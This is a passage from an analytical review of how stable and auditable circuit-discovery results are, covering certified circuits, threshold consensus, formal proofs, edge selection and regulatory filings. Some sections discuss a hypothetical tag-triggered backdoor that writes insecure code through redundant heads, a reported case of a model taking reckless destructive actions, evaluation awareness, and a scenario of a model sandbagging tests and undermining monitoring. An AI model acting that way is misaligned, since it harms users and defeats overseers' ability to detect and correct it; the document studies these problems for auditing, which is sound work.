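The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same on any dataset within r edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. Suppose a search includes neuron A unless one image is present. On a dataset without that image, every run includes A, so the method certifies A. After the analyst inserts the image, only the 60% of runs that delete it include A. A still has a majority, but 60% is below τ, so the method abstains and A drops out of the circuit. An edit can also add a component to the circuit by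 moving its share of runs from just below τ to just above it.

The proof does show that, within r edits, no component can go from certified in to certified out, or the reverse, except through statistical error. A stronger guarantee, that a component stays certified, requires its inclusion probability to exceed τ + (1 − pʳ). With the image settings and one edit, this threshold is 1.35, which no probability can exceed. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.85, it is about 0.90 for five edits, so an analyst can get the stronger guarantee, but only with a dataset large enough to remain usable after losing 99% of its examples.

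### Results on images and language

Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier. The most accurate certified circuits on ImageNet kept 34% of the neurons, compared with 70% for the most accurate ordinary circuits. The table gives these circuits' accuracy on images of their own class.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
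|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

These figures are weak evidence of faithfulness. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%, because the test contains only images labelled as crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a circuit that is right 94% of the time cannot be reproducing the behaviour of a model that is right 7% of the time. The high scores on ImageNet-O, where the objects belong to none of the model's classes, also suggest that the circuits are biased towards one class. An auditor would need to test each circuit on images of other classes too. The ImageNet test also used the same images as the search for the circuits.

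Anani and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that abstention removes misleading cues, and they have some visual evidence for this. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons on which the method abstained mostly responded to hands, wrists and other features not specific to watches.

They also ran the method 40 times with different random seeds on each of the 100 classes. The average overlap between runs was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Only the random deletions changed between runs, so this shows that 1,000 votes are enough to make the vote nearly repeatable, but it does not test new images. The ordinary search has no random step, so its circuits would match perfectly across runs on the same images. Repeating the search on the shifted datasets was more informative, and certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet originals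 than ordinary circuits did.

For GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG as the base search, with 100 prompts per task. The certified IOI circuit, whose certificate covers nine edits, reached 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges than the ordinary circuit, though it still had about 4,200.

The certificate they report for 50 edits on Greater-Than needs more caution. Each prompt was deleted with probability 0.99, so about 37% of random samples from 100 prompts are empty. If the search returned no edges for an empty sample, no edge could reach the required 90% of votes. If the program redraws until it has at least one prompt, the same argument as before guarantees the majority for only 29 substitutions.

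### A certificate for an arbitrary order

None of these experiments tests the visiting order, because the base searches score all components at once. Suppose an auditor uses ACDC as the base search instead, and the model contains an OR gate, where either of two heads, a and b, is enough. If ACDC always visits a first, it deletes a and keeps b in all 1,000 runs, whichever prompts remain. The method certifies that b is in the circuit and a is not. Another auditor whose copy of ACDC visits b first gets the opposite certificate. Both certificates are valid, since they cover only edits to the dataset.

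The auditors could avoid this by shuffling the order before every run. Each head would then appear in about 500 of the 1,000 circuits, and the method would abstain on both. The formula for r would still hold, because the order would be drawn independently of the data. But the certified circuit would contain neither head and might fail at the task, so the auditors would have to test its faithfulness separately.

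They would also need much more compute. The image searches calculate each image's scores once and reuse them, so 1,000 votes take 2.4 seconds, compared with one second for a single circuit. ACDC can't reuse scores this way because each decision depends on the earlier ones. One of Conmy and colleagues' IOI runs took eight minutes, and at that rate 1,000 runs would occupy a GPU for five and a half days.

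### Agreement across pruning settings

Voting over the data does not show whether a different threshold would give a different circuit. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) addresses this by adapting stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010), a statistical method that repeats a selection procedure on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the variables selected often. According to Parekh, the original method controls the rate of false discoveries under a symmetry condition called exchangeability. CIRCUS keeps the data fixed and varies the pruning settings, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

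CIRCUS works on attribution graphs. The nodes of these graphs include learned features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and the weighted edges estimate how strongly one node affects another on a single prompt. Analysts usually prune such a graph with two thresholds, which set how much of the total influence the remaining nodes and edges must account for. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under B pairs of thresholds and calculates an inclusion frequency for each edge:

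s(e) = (number of settings that keep edge e) / B

Edges with a frequency of 1 form the strict consensus, or core. Parekh calls edges with a frequency of at least 0.5 but below 1 contingent and recommends reporting them as alternatives. Edges with a frequency below 0.5 count as noise that the analyst should reject.

If the settings can be ordered from loosest to strictest, the strict consensus is just the circuit from the strictest one. Parekh therefore pairs a strict threshold on nodes with a loose one on edges, and vice versa. For example, (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but many of the edges between them, and (0.9, 0.95) does the opposite. This may not add much, because an edge that survives both pairs would probably also survive (0.6, 0.95). The consensus is then likely to resemble the circuit from that single strict setting, which Parekh did not include.

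Across nine crossed settings, circuits from different settings overlapped by only about a third on average, so the circuit depends heavily on the thresholds. The strict consensus kept 81% of the attributed influence on 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and 89% on 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh reports that the consensus was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. Computing it added 5.5% to the graph-building time.

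The comparison with random edges is less convincing. On Gemma, the consensus beat an equal number of edges drawn at random from the union on 37 of 50 prompts. When Parekh used five settings instead of nine, the consensus did so on only 20.

Parekh got better evidence by intervening on the model. On 20 prompts, he or she replaced the activations of the consensus nodes with those from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes, 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes with similar influence. Replacing all the nodes in the union gave 34.2. The consensus nodes affect the output, but the nodes that CIRCUS leaves out account for a large part of the effect.

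A frequency of 1 means only that an edge survives every listed threshold on one graph. CIRCUS does not vary the prompt within a graph, the method for estimating effects, or the trained dictionary that supplies the features. Not varying the dictionary is a serious gap, because many features change when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a new seed.

### Guarantees for ranges of inputs and replacement signals

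*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces sampled tests of faithfulness with proofs. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove a limit on a network's output for every input in a range. This makes two guarantees possible:

- Input robustness: for every input within a distance ε of the chosen examples, the circuit's output differs from the full model's by at most δ.
- Patching robustness: on the chosen examples, the difference stays within δ for every replacement signal that inputs from a given range could produce in the ablated components.

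Patching robustness requires the circuit to work with every replacement signal in a given range. This removes most of the choice between signals, but the analyst still has to choose the range.

To prove input robustness, the program joins the full network to a copy restricted to the circuit, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. The search works like ACDC, except that it deletes a component only if the guarantee still holds without it. The table compares this method with the same search using ordinary tests on sampled inputs.

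| Task | Components in the model | Average size, ordinary and certified | Ordinary circuits that are robust | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 and 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 and 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 and 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

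The ordinary searches took less than a second. Their circuits were only slightly smaller than the certified ones, but most failed somewhere in the input range. Each certified circuit covers just three images and slight variations of them, so it does not describe how the network recognises a digit in general. Proving patching robustness was harder still: on CIFAR-10 it took 90 minutes, and the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

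These models are far smaller than language models. At the CIFAR-10 rate of about 41 seconds per component, checking the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take more than two weeks, even if each proof were no harder. The proofs would be much harder, though, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers.

### Minimal circuits still depend on order

The certified search visits later layers first, in index order within each layer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that this order influences the circuit. Stronger grades of minimality reduce the influence but do not remove it.

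A single pruning pass guarantees little in general, but repeating it until it removes nothing more gives a locally minimal circuit. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit fail, one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, which contains no smaller faithful circuit.

A subset-minimal result can still depend on the order in which the search visits components. Suppose a model needs either component a alone, or b and c together. A search that visits a first deletes it and must keep b and c, while a search that visits b and c first deletes both and keeps a. Both results are subset-minimal, but one is twice the size of the other. Cardinal minimality, which requires the fewest components overall, would select a here, but it would not break the tie in an OR gate, where either component alone is enough.

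*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that its combined test of input and patching robustness is monotonic under certain conditions. One condition is that if different inputs produce certain signals in different components, some single input can produce all of those signals at once. Two components that always carry the same signal break this condition, because no input can make one of them 0 and the other 1. The proof therefore does not apply to a model that contains exact duplicates, which are the simplest kind of redundancy.

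A more useful idea for auditors is the blocking set, a set of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. If the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set, so the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set of components that does this. In the example where either a alone or b and c together form a faithful circuit, the smallest blocking sets are {a, b} and {a, c}. Component a belongs to both, so a alone is the smallest circuit. An OR gate has just one minimal blocking set, {a, b}, so either head alone is a smallest circuit.

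A complete list of blocking sets does not depend on the visiting order, and it shows the redundancy directly. If two heads form an OR gate, so that either one alone can produce the behaviour, a company that wants to disable the behaviour would find both heads in the blocking set but only one in a minimal circuit.

The search is difficult because the number of combinations is large. For the digit network, it covered sets of up to three neurons and took thousands of proofs per image. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, but only 12,090 pairs of heads and MLPs, which an auditor could test with ordinary ablation instead of proofs. That test would find redundant pairs of components, but not redundant groups of three or more.

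### Choosing edges from noisy scores

The usual way to turn EAP-IG's scores into a circuit is a greedy method, which starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into components it has already chosen. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced it with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. In this example the circuit may have only two edges:

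| Route | Edge into the output | Edge from the input | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Through Y | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The greedy method takes the 0.50 edge first and then the 0.45 edge that feeds it. It never considers the 0.90 edge because it has not chosen Y. The integer program chooses the route through Y. It gives each edge a variable xₑ that is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 otherwise, then maximises the sum of a(e)·xₑ, where a(e) is the edge's score, using at most k edges. Every component in the circuit must have an incoming and an outgoing edge, except that the input needs only an outgoing edge and the output only an incoming one.

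Looking at all combinations removes the dependence on early choices, but ties remain. In the OR gate, EAP-IG moves both heads' signals from 0 to 1 together, so it gives them the same score. If the size limit allows only one head, the two possible circuits have equal total scores, and the solver's choice may depend on the order in which the program lists the edges. An analyst can check for this by forbidding the first solution and solving again. If the new total is as high, the choice between the two circuits was arbitrary. Exact ties are probably rare in trained models, but a near-tie can easily reverse on a new sample of prompts.

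To reduce the noise in the scores, Nikankin and colleagues also resampled the prompts ten times and rescored every edge. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. They keep an edge only if the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation) / √10

lies entirely on one side of a cut-off. This filter is too lenient. The standard deviation across resampled datasets already estimates how uncertain the score is, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.012 gets an interval from about 0.003 to 0.017, and passes if the cut-off is zero. Yet if its scores follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of the resampled datasets would give it a negative score. More resampling would narrow the interval further, without making the edge any more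 reliable.

Nikankin and colleagues compared combinations of these methods against greedy selection on six pairs of models and tasks. On each of two measures of faithfulness, the chosen combination did better on four pairs and worse on two. Most of the gains were small, and the integer program becomes slow when a model has many edges. They did not measure how much circuits from separate runs agree, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuits became more stable.

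The integer program raised the total score much more than it raised faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores themselves are inaccurate. Methods such as CEAP, which corrects how EAP-IG weights its gradients, address this inaccuracy.

### Consensus or union

None of these methods has been shown to remove the effect of visiting order, so an analyst who uses ACDC still has to run several orders and combine the resulting circuits. The strict consensus keeps edges that appear in every circuit, and the union keeps edges that appear in any. When redundant routes lead different runs to keep different edges, the consensus leaves those edges out and the union includes them.

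Suppose either of two routes is enough, and each random order keeps one of them with equal probability. All m orders keep the same route with probability 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, or 2^(1−m). In every other case, each route is missing from at least one circuit and present in at least one. The consensus then contains neither route and the union contains both, which happens with probability 1 − 2^(1−m):

| Random orders | Probability that the consensus has neither route and the union has both |
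|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 87.5% |
| 8 | 99.2% |

The consensus can therefore leave out the whole mechanism, and this becomes more likely as the analyst tries more orders. A majority vote is no better, because with an odd number of orders it always keeps exactly one route, and chance decides which. Keeping the smallest circuit, as an analyst might do with a model like the one in *LAWFUL*, also leaves only one route.

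The union needs more orders when there are more routes. With five equally likely routes, eight orders have only a 32% chance of finding them all, and a 95% chance requires 21 orders. An analyst who applied the CIRCUS categories to visiting orders would reject all five routes as noise, because each appears in only about a fifth of the circuits.

A low inclusion frequency can therefore mean that an edge is unimportant or that it has substitutes. To tell these apart, the analyst can look for pairs of edges where every circuit contains exactly one of the two. Eight orders are too few for this in a large search. The reordering test on GPT-2 small left 434 disputed edges, which form 93,961 pairs. If each edge appeared in half of the circuits independently, about 370 pairs would show this pattern by chance after eight orders, but fewer than one would after 20. The analyst can then delete both edges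 of a pair that shows the pattern from the full model and check whether this does much more damage than deleting either one.

The right way to combine the runs depends on what the auditor wants to claim:

| Claim | What to report | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no substitute for this edge | Strict consensus | Orders that also mix the layers |
| These edges are enough to produce the behaviour | Any one faithful circuit | Faithfulness on new prompts |
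| Removing these edges disables the behaviour | Union, or a blocking set | Ablation of the whole set in the full model |
| The model uses this route and no other | None of these | Separate and joint ablation of each route |

The union will usually include edges that are unnecessary for the behaviour, and removing them may damage the model's other abilities. The consensus is useful to an auditor who wants a short list of edges to examine closely, as long as nobody treats the list as a complete circuit.

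## What high-stakes decisions ask of this evidence, and the stability they need

How stable a circuit has to be depends on how people will use it. A researcher looking for ideas can work with a circuit that changes between runs, but a company needs a stable one if it is assuring a regulator that its model has only one way to produce a behaviour. Developers already use evidence from inside their models when they decide whether to train or release them, but it comes mainly from learned features and classifiers rather than circuits.

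### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and risks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes a behavioural audit as the most comprehensive alignment test the company runs. The audit examines what the model does in thousands of simulated scenarios.

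Interpretability evidence is secondary to behavioural evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. About four of its more than 200 pages cover "white-box" analyses of the model's internal activity, and these come after the behavioural results, in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Neither the summary nor the table of contents mentions circuits. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk in this card from very low to low, because of what models did in recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a finding about their internals.

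White-box evidence can still affect how people interpret a model's behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. The company cited interpretability analyses as a sign that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. This could affect the choice of remedy, since a model that misjudges a situation may need different training from one that registers a rule and breaks it.

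Earlier analyses of this kind used the feature dictionaries covered in the previous section. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and analysts used gradients to identify the causally important ones. The results may therefore depend on the dictionary's random seed and miss redundant parts of the model.

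Anthropic has since turned white-box readings into a score, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2.

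If each share came from 1,000 independent transcripts, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about two percentage points. Chance could then easily produce the one-point gap, but probably not the seven-point gap. But this calculation leaves out the dictionary's seed, the judge's variation between runs and the choice of 6 as the cut-off. To compare models, a reader needs to know how much the shares change when these vary.

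cheema has a different objection, which is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Counting transcripts cannot provide one. An analyst would have to suppress the internal signal and measure what the model does differently.

Outside evaluators may not have checked this evidence either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, but it studied whether the model would speed up AI research (METR, 2026). METR says its summary does not attempt to assess the model's alignment properties.

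### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare one before training a frontier model with reinforcement learning. Several senior managers would review it, and each could veto the training run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

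OpenAI's proposal has three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists measures including cleaning the training data, isolating test environments and pausing a run automatically after an alert, none of which involves a circuit. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

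OpenAI monitors models by running activation classifiers on every token they generate and passing possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These classifiers serve the same purpose as the probes in the previous section, so their classifications matter more than the direction they use inside the model.

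The company's later statements also emphasise other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists protections including sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls. It defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which does not require identifying the components responsible.

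Claims about mechanisms would matter more if developers could no longer trust behavioural tests. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic considered a hypothetical scenario in which developers can't rule out that a model could deliberately underperform on capability tests and undermine monitoring. Reassuring test results would then be weak evidence, and the safety case might have to depend heavily on a claim about what happens inside the model.

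### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the preprint that measured a 73.2% flip rate for claims about circuits, quotes the relevant provisions as amended in July 2026:

- Annex IV, point 2(b), asks for the general logic of the system and its algorithms.
- Annex IV, point 2(e), asks for an assessment of the technical measures that people need to interpret its outputs.
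- Article 86(1) entitles a person subject to certain automated decisions to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these provisions mentions circuits. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the documentation, but a provider could also describe a system's general logic through its inputs, design and training objective. A provider that submits a circuit as evidence has to show that the circuit is stable.

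The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Mahale also tested statements that tell the person affected by a decision which part of the input mattered. In the vaguest version, which allowed only two possible claims, two specifications produced different claims 39.5% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% if both claims were equally common. The 39.5% figure pools circuits of very different sizes, so analysts who agreed on a size might disagree less. But a person deciding whether to contest a decision, such as a refused loan, needs the stated reason to hold whichever specification the analyst chose.

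### Four claims about one backdoor

People can use a circuit to support at least four claims about part of a model: that it contributes to a behaviour, that it is enough to produce the behaviour, that removing it removes the behaviour, and that the model has no other way to produce it. Order dependence affects these claims very differently.

Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain tag. Two attention heads, a and b, detect the tag, and either can switch on the backdoor alone. ACDC deletes whichever head it visits first and reports the other, so one auditor may find a while another, whose run visits the heads in a different order, finds b.

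| Claim in the first auditor's report | Is it true? | Relation to the second report, which names a |
|---|---|---|
| Head b contributes to the backdoor | Yes | Compatible, since both heads contribute |
| Head b is sufficient for the backdoor | Yes | Compatible, since each head is sufficient |
| Removing b removes the backdoor | No | The same claim about a is also false |
| The backdoor has no route except b | No | The two reports contradict each other, and both are wrong |

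Order barely weakens the claim that a head contributes. Each report is incomplete, but each lists a head that carries the signal. An auditor can confirm this by starting from a run without the tag and restoring only that head's signal, which switches the backdoor on. The claim that a head plays no part is much less safe, because each report omits a head that matters.

Sufficiency also holds when the order changes, as long as the auditor tests it. Route b still produces the backdoor when every other route is ablated, and so does route a in the second auditor's test.

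The claim about removal is false, but the auditor can easily check it by ablating b in the full model and entering a prompt with the tag. The insecure code still appears. Partial success is harder to interpret. Masiak and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ablating about 3% of a model's attention heads cut a backdoor's success rate by more than 90% in the best case, but the effect did not replicate across types of backdoor. A 90% reduction supports the claim that those heads contribute to the backdoor, but not that ablating them removes it.

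The claim that no other route exists fails completely. It concerns everything outside b, so no test of b alone can establish it. Running the search in both orders would reveal a and b, and ablating both might stop the backdoor on every test prompt. But a third route could exist that responds only when the tag appears in Cyrillic letters. If none of the prompts contain such a tag, nothing in the search would favor keeping that route, whatever the order.

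### Stability for each kind of choice

Yu and Kumbier (2020) made stability one of three principles for trustworthy data science, alongside predictability and computability. In their account, a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's judgement calls. Méloux and colleagues draw on these principles when they ask circuit researchers to resample their prompts and routinely report stability.

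An audit needs a separate standard for each kind of change, because some changes should have no effect and others should have a limited one:

| What changes | What the result should do | What the provider should file |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting order, head numbering, seed, batch size | Stay exactly the same, or vary by a reported amount | Conclusions from repeated random runs |
| The team running the analysis | Lead to the same conclusion | Code, settings, prompts and access for testing |
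| The sample of prompts | Vary within a stated margin | Results on resampled and fresh prompts |
| Metric, threshold, circuit size | Support the same conclusion across a declared range | The share of settings that support it |
| Which redundant route the search keeps | Include every route found | The union of the circuits, with joint ablations |

A method's result can still depend on the order in which it visits heads, even when that order is fixed. If a regulator told everyone to visit heads in ascending order, two auditors would agree, but only because they shared an arbitrary rule. An auditor can test for this dependence by renumbering the heads in a layer and rearranging the model's weights to match, which leaves every prediction unchanged apart from rounding. The search should then return the same heads under their new numbers. If it returns different heads, the result depends on the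 numbering.

To repeat an analysis, another team needs access to the model as well as instructions. METR tested Opus 5.5 through an API for ten business days. An ordinary API returns a model's outputs but does not let outsiders ablate its components. A second team would need either the weights or an agreement that the provider will run the tests the team chooses.

OpenAI's proposal for capability limits on superintelligent systems has a similar weakness. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own models' progress on this measure. But the values come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

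For defensible choices, the provider could use the filability rule, which sets the share of declared settings that must support a claim. This share has to be measured on the conclusion, not just the circuit, because Mahale found that different settings most affect the two. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the metric for only 0.7%. Yet fixing the metric made the filed claims more consistent than fixing any other setting did. A standards body that tried to stabilise circuit size could therefore leave the claims almost as unstable as before.

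In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits with different edges performed about equally well on each other's data. An auditor who only wanted to know whether such a circuit can copy rare words could therefore accept the differences in edges.

The provider should therefore write down the conclusion, and the rule for deriving it from a circuit, before running the search. Otherwise, it could respond to every disagreement by making the claim vaguer. The rule also needs testing. Mahale tried ten ways of grouping circuits by size, and the flip rate stayed between 70% and 77%, so the result did not depend much on where the size boundaries were.

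### How many orders to test

An analyst can use a short calculation to decide how many orders to run. Suppose a provider has filed a conclusion, and p is the probability that a new random order would lead to a different one. If the orders are independent, the probability that n new orders all reproduce the filed conclusion is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the disagreement rate p were 5%, the probability that 59 orders all agreed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. If all 59 do agree, the analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 5%. Fifty-eight orders are not enough, because the probability would be 5.10%. A bound of 1% requires 299 orders that all agree, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is 4.95%.

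The table assumes eight minutes per search, the time that Conmy and colleagues reported for one ACDC run on GPT-2 small.

| New orders, all in agreement | Upper bound on disagreement, 95% confidence | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 1 hour |
| 20 | 14% | 3 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 8 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 40 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 17 days |

The run that produced the filed conclusion does not count towards the total. The analyst also has to fix the number of orders in advance. Someone who plans 59 orders, sees a disagreement and adds more until the result looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence. An analyst who wants to allow for one disagreement should plan 93 orders, since at most one disagreement in 93 also gives a bound of 5%.

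A 5% bound limits how often a random order leads to a conclusion different from the one filed. If two auditors each pick a random order, both will reproduce the filed conclusion at least 0.95² of the time, or about 90%, so they could disagree with each other in nearly 10% of cases.

The exact list of edges in the GPT-2 small circuit would almost certainly fail this test. In the reordering experiment by Chen, Jin and colleagues, 434 edges appeared under some orders but not others. A broader conclusion, such as which layers contain most of the circuit, might pass.

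The bound covers only the kind of variation the analyst sampled. If every run shuffled the heads only within layers, the bound from 59 agreements does not apply to orders that mix the layers. The analyst can cover more by drawing a new order, seed and sample of prompts for each run. The bound then applies to all three together, although the analyst could not tell from a disagreement which of them caused it.

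Mahale computes no p-values across specifications because a designed grid is not an independent sample. An analyst can draw defensible settings at random from a declared list and apply the same formula, but the result bounds only the share of settings on that list that disagree, not how often real analysts would disagree.

Agreement between orders also cannot show that no other route exists. If the search keeps a route in only 1% of orders, that route has a 55% chance of never appearing in 59 runs. No number of runs would reveal a route that the search always deletes.

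### Testing whether the tool is correct

A tool can be perfectly stable and still be wrong, so a provider has to test correctness separately. One way is to run the tool on models where researchers have planted the mechanism. Geng and colleagues used ten small models with built-in circuits. If a tool recovered the circuit in all ten, then by the same formula its failure rate on similar models could still be as high as 26%.

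Planted circuits should include the kind of structure that causes the problem. A provider that wants to claim that its tool finds every redundant route could deliberately train a model with two routes to the same behaviour and check whether the tool reports both. A tool that finds every single-route circuit might still find only one of the two.

Small artificial models may be easier to analyse than real ones. Masiak and colleagues planted backdoors in ordinary language models, which is a more realistic test. However, a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response may still be simpler than a behaviour that arises during normal training.

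The other test is to run the tool on a model with nothing to find. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list random models, scrambled labels and shuffled weights as suitable baselines. An auditor should turn the circuits found in these baselines into written claims, using the same program as for the real model. If an untrained model also yields the claim "the behaviour is in early layers", that claim probably reflects the method or the network's architecture.

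### When a direct test is enough

A provider might object that most of this is unnecessary. If ablating a set of components stops the backdoor, the problem is solved, even if another search would have chosen a different set. Engineers often rely on repairs without having a unique explanation of the fault.

This objection is largely right for claims about removal. The necessity test that Masiak and colleagues apply to held-out prompts does not depend on how they found the circuit, so a provider can use any set of components that passes.

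The quality of the search still affects the side effects. In ordinary LoRA adapters, the circuits that Masiak and colleagues found covered half or more of the adapter and were no more specific than random sets of the same size. With their sparse adapters, the models followed instructions after ablation about as well as a model that had never had the backdoor, provided the adapter covered several layers. A provider should therefore measure what else the repair changes.

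A direct test also covers only the inputs that someone tried. If the backdoor never activates on 3,000 independent prompts that contain the trigger, its success rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At just under that rate, 10,000 such prompts a day would still activate it nearly ten times. The bound also doesn't apply to other triggers. Masiak and colleagues knew the trigger because they had put it there, but an auditor examining someone else's model usually won't know it.

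Evaluation awareness makes this worse. If a model behaves differently when it treats a situation as a test, adding more test prompts won't make them representative of the prompts it receives in use. The scores for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 suggest this is a practical concern, although they don't measure how much the behaviour changes.

A reliable claim that no other route to the behaviour exists would help here, because it would cover untested inputs. But this is the claim that current circuit searches support least well. Until that changes, a provider can file a narrower statement that, after the ablation, the behaviour did not appear on a described set of inputs, at a stated confidence. The provider can widen the set with new templates, languages and deliberate attempts to bring the behaviour back, and keep monitoring the model after release.

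### Who would set the standard

Providers have no agreed standard for filing such a statement. Lan and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard keeps interpretability findings out of safety-critical uses, because the people who would rely on the findings cannot certify that they are valid. They give the example of two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their experimental methods made their results impossible to compare.

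They propose a system with three components. On a shared platform, researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms that now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Experts would turn recurring lessons into written guidelines. Auditors would trace each claim back to the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims it depends on.

That last component, the record of dependencies, would be especially useful for unstable tools. Suppose a provider's safety case cites a circuit, and someone later finds that the circuit changes with the search's visiting order. An auditor could use the record to find every other filing that relied on the same search and check what each one claimed. A claim that the circuit contributes to the behavior would probably still hold, but a claim that no other routes exist would not.

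Lan and colleagues' example guidelines are general. For activation patching, they advise researchers to use several prompt distributions and track how the outcome varies, but they do not say how much variation is acceptable. They present the guidelines as starting points and leave the details to the community.

They also want the guidelines to set minimum requirements and remain open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Stability tests carry this risk because a provider could pass under all 59 orders by making a claim too vague for any of them to contradict.
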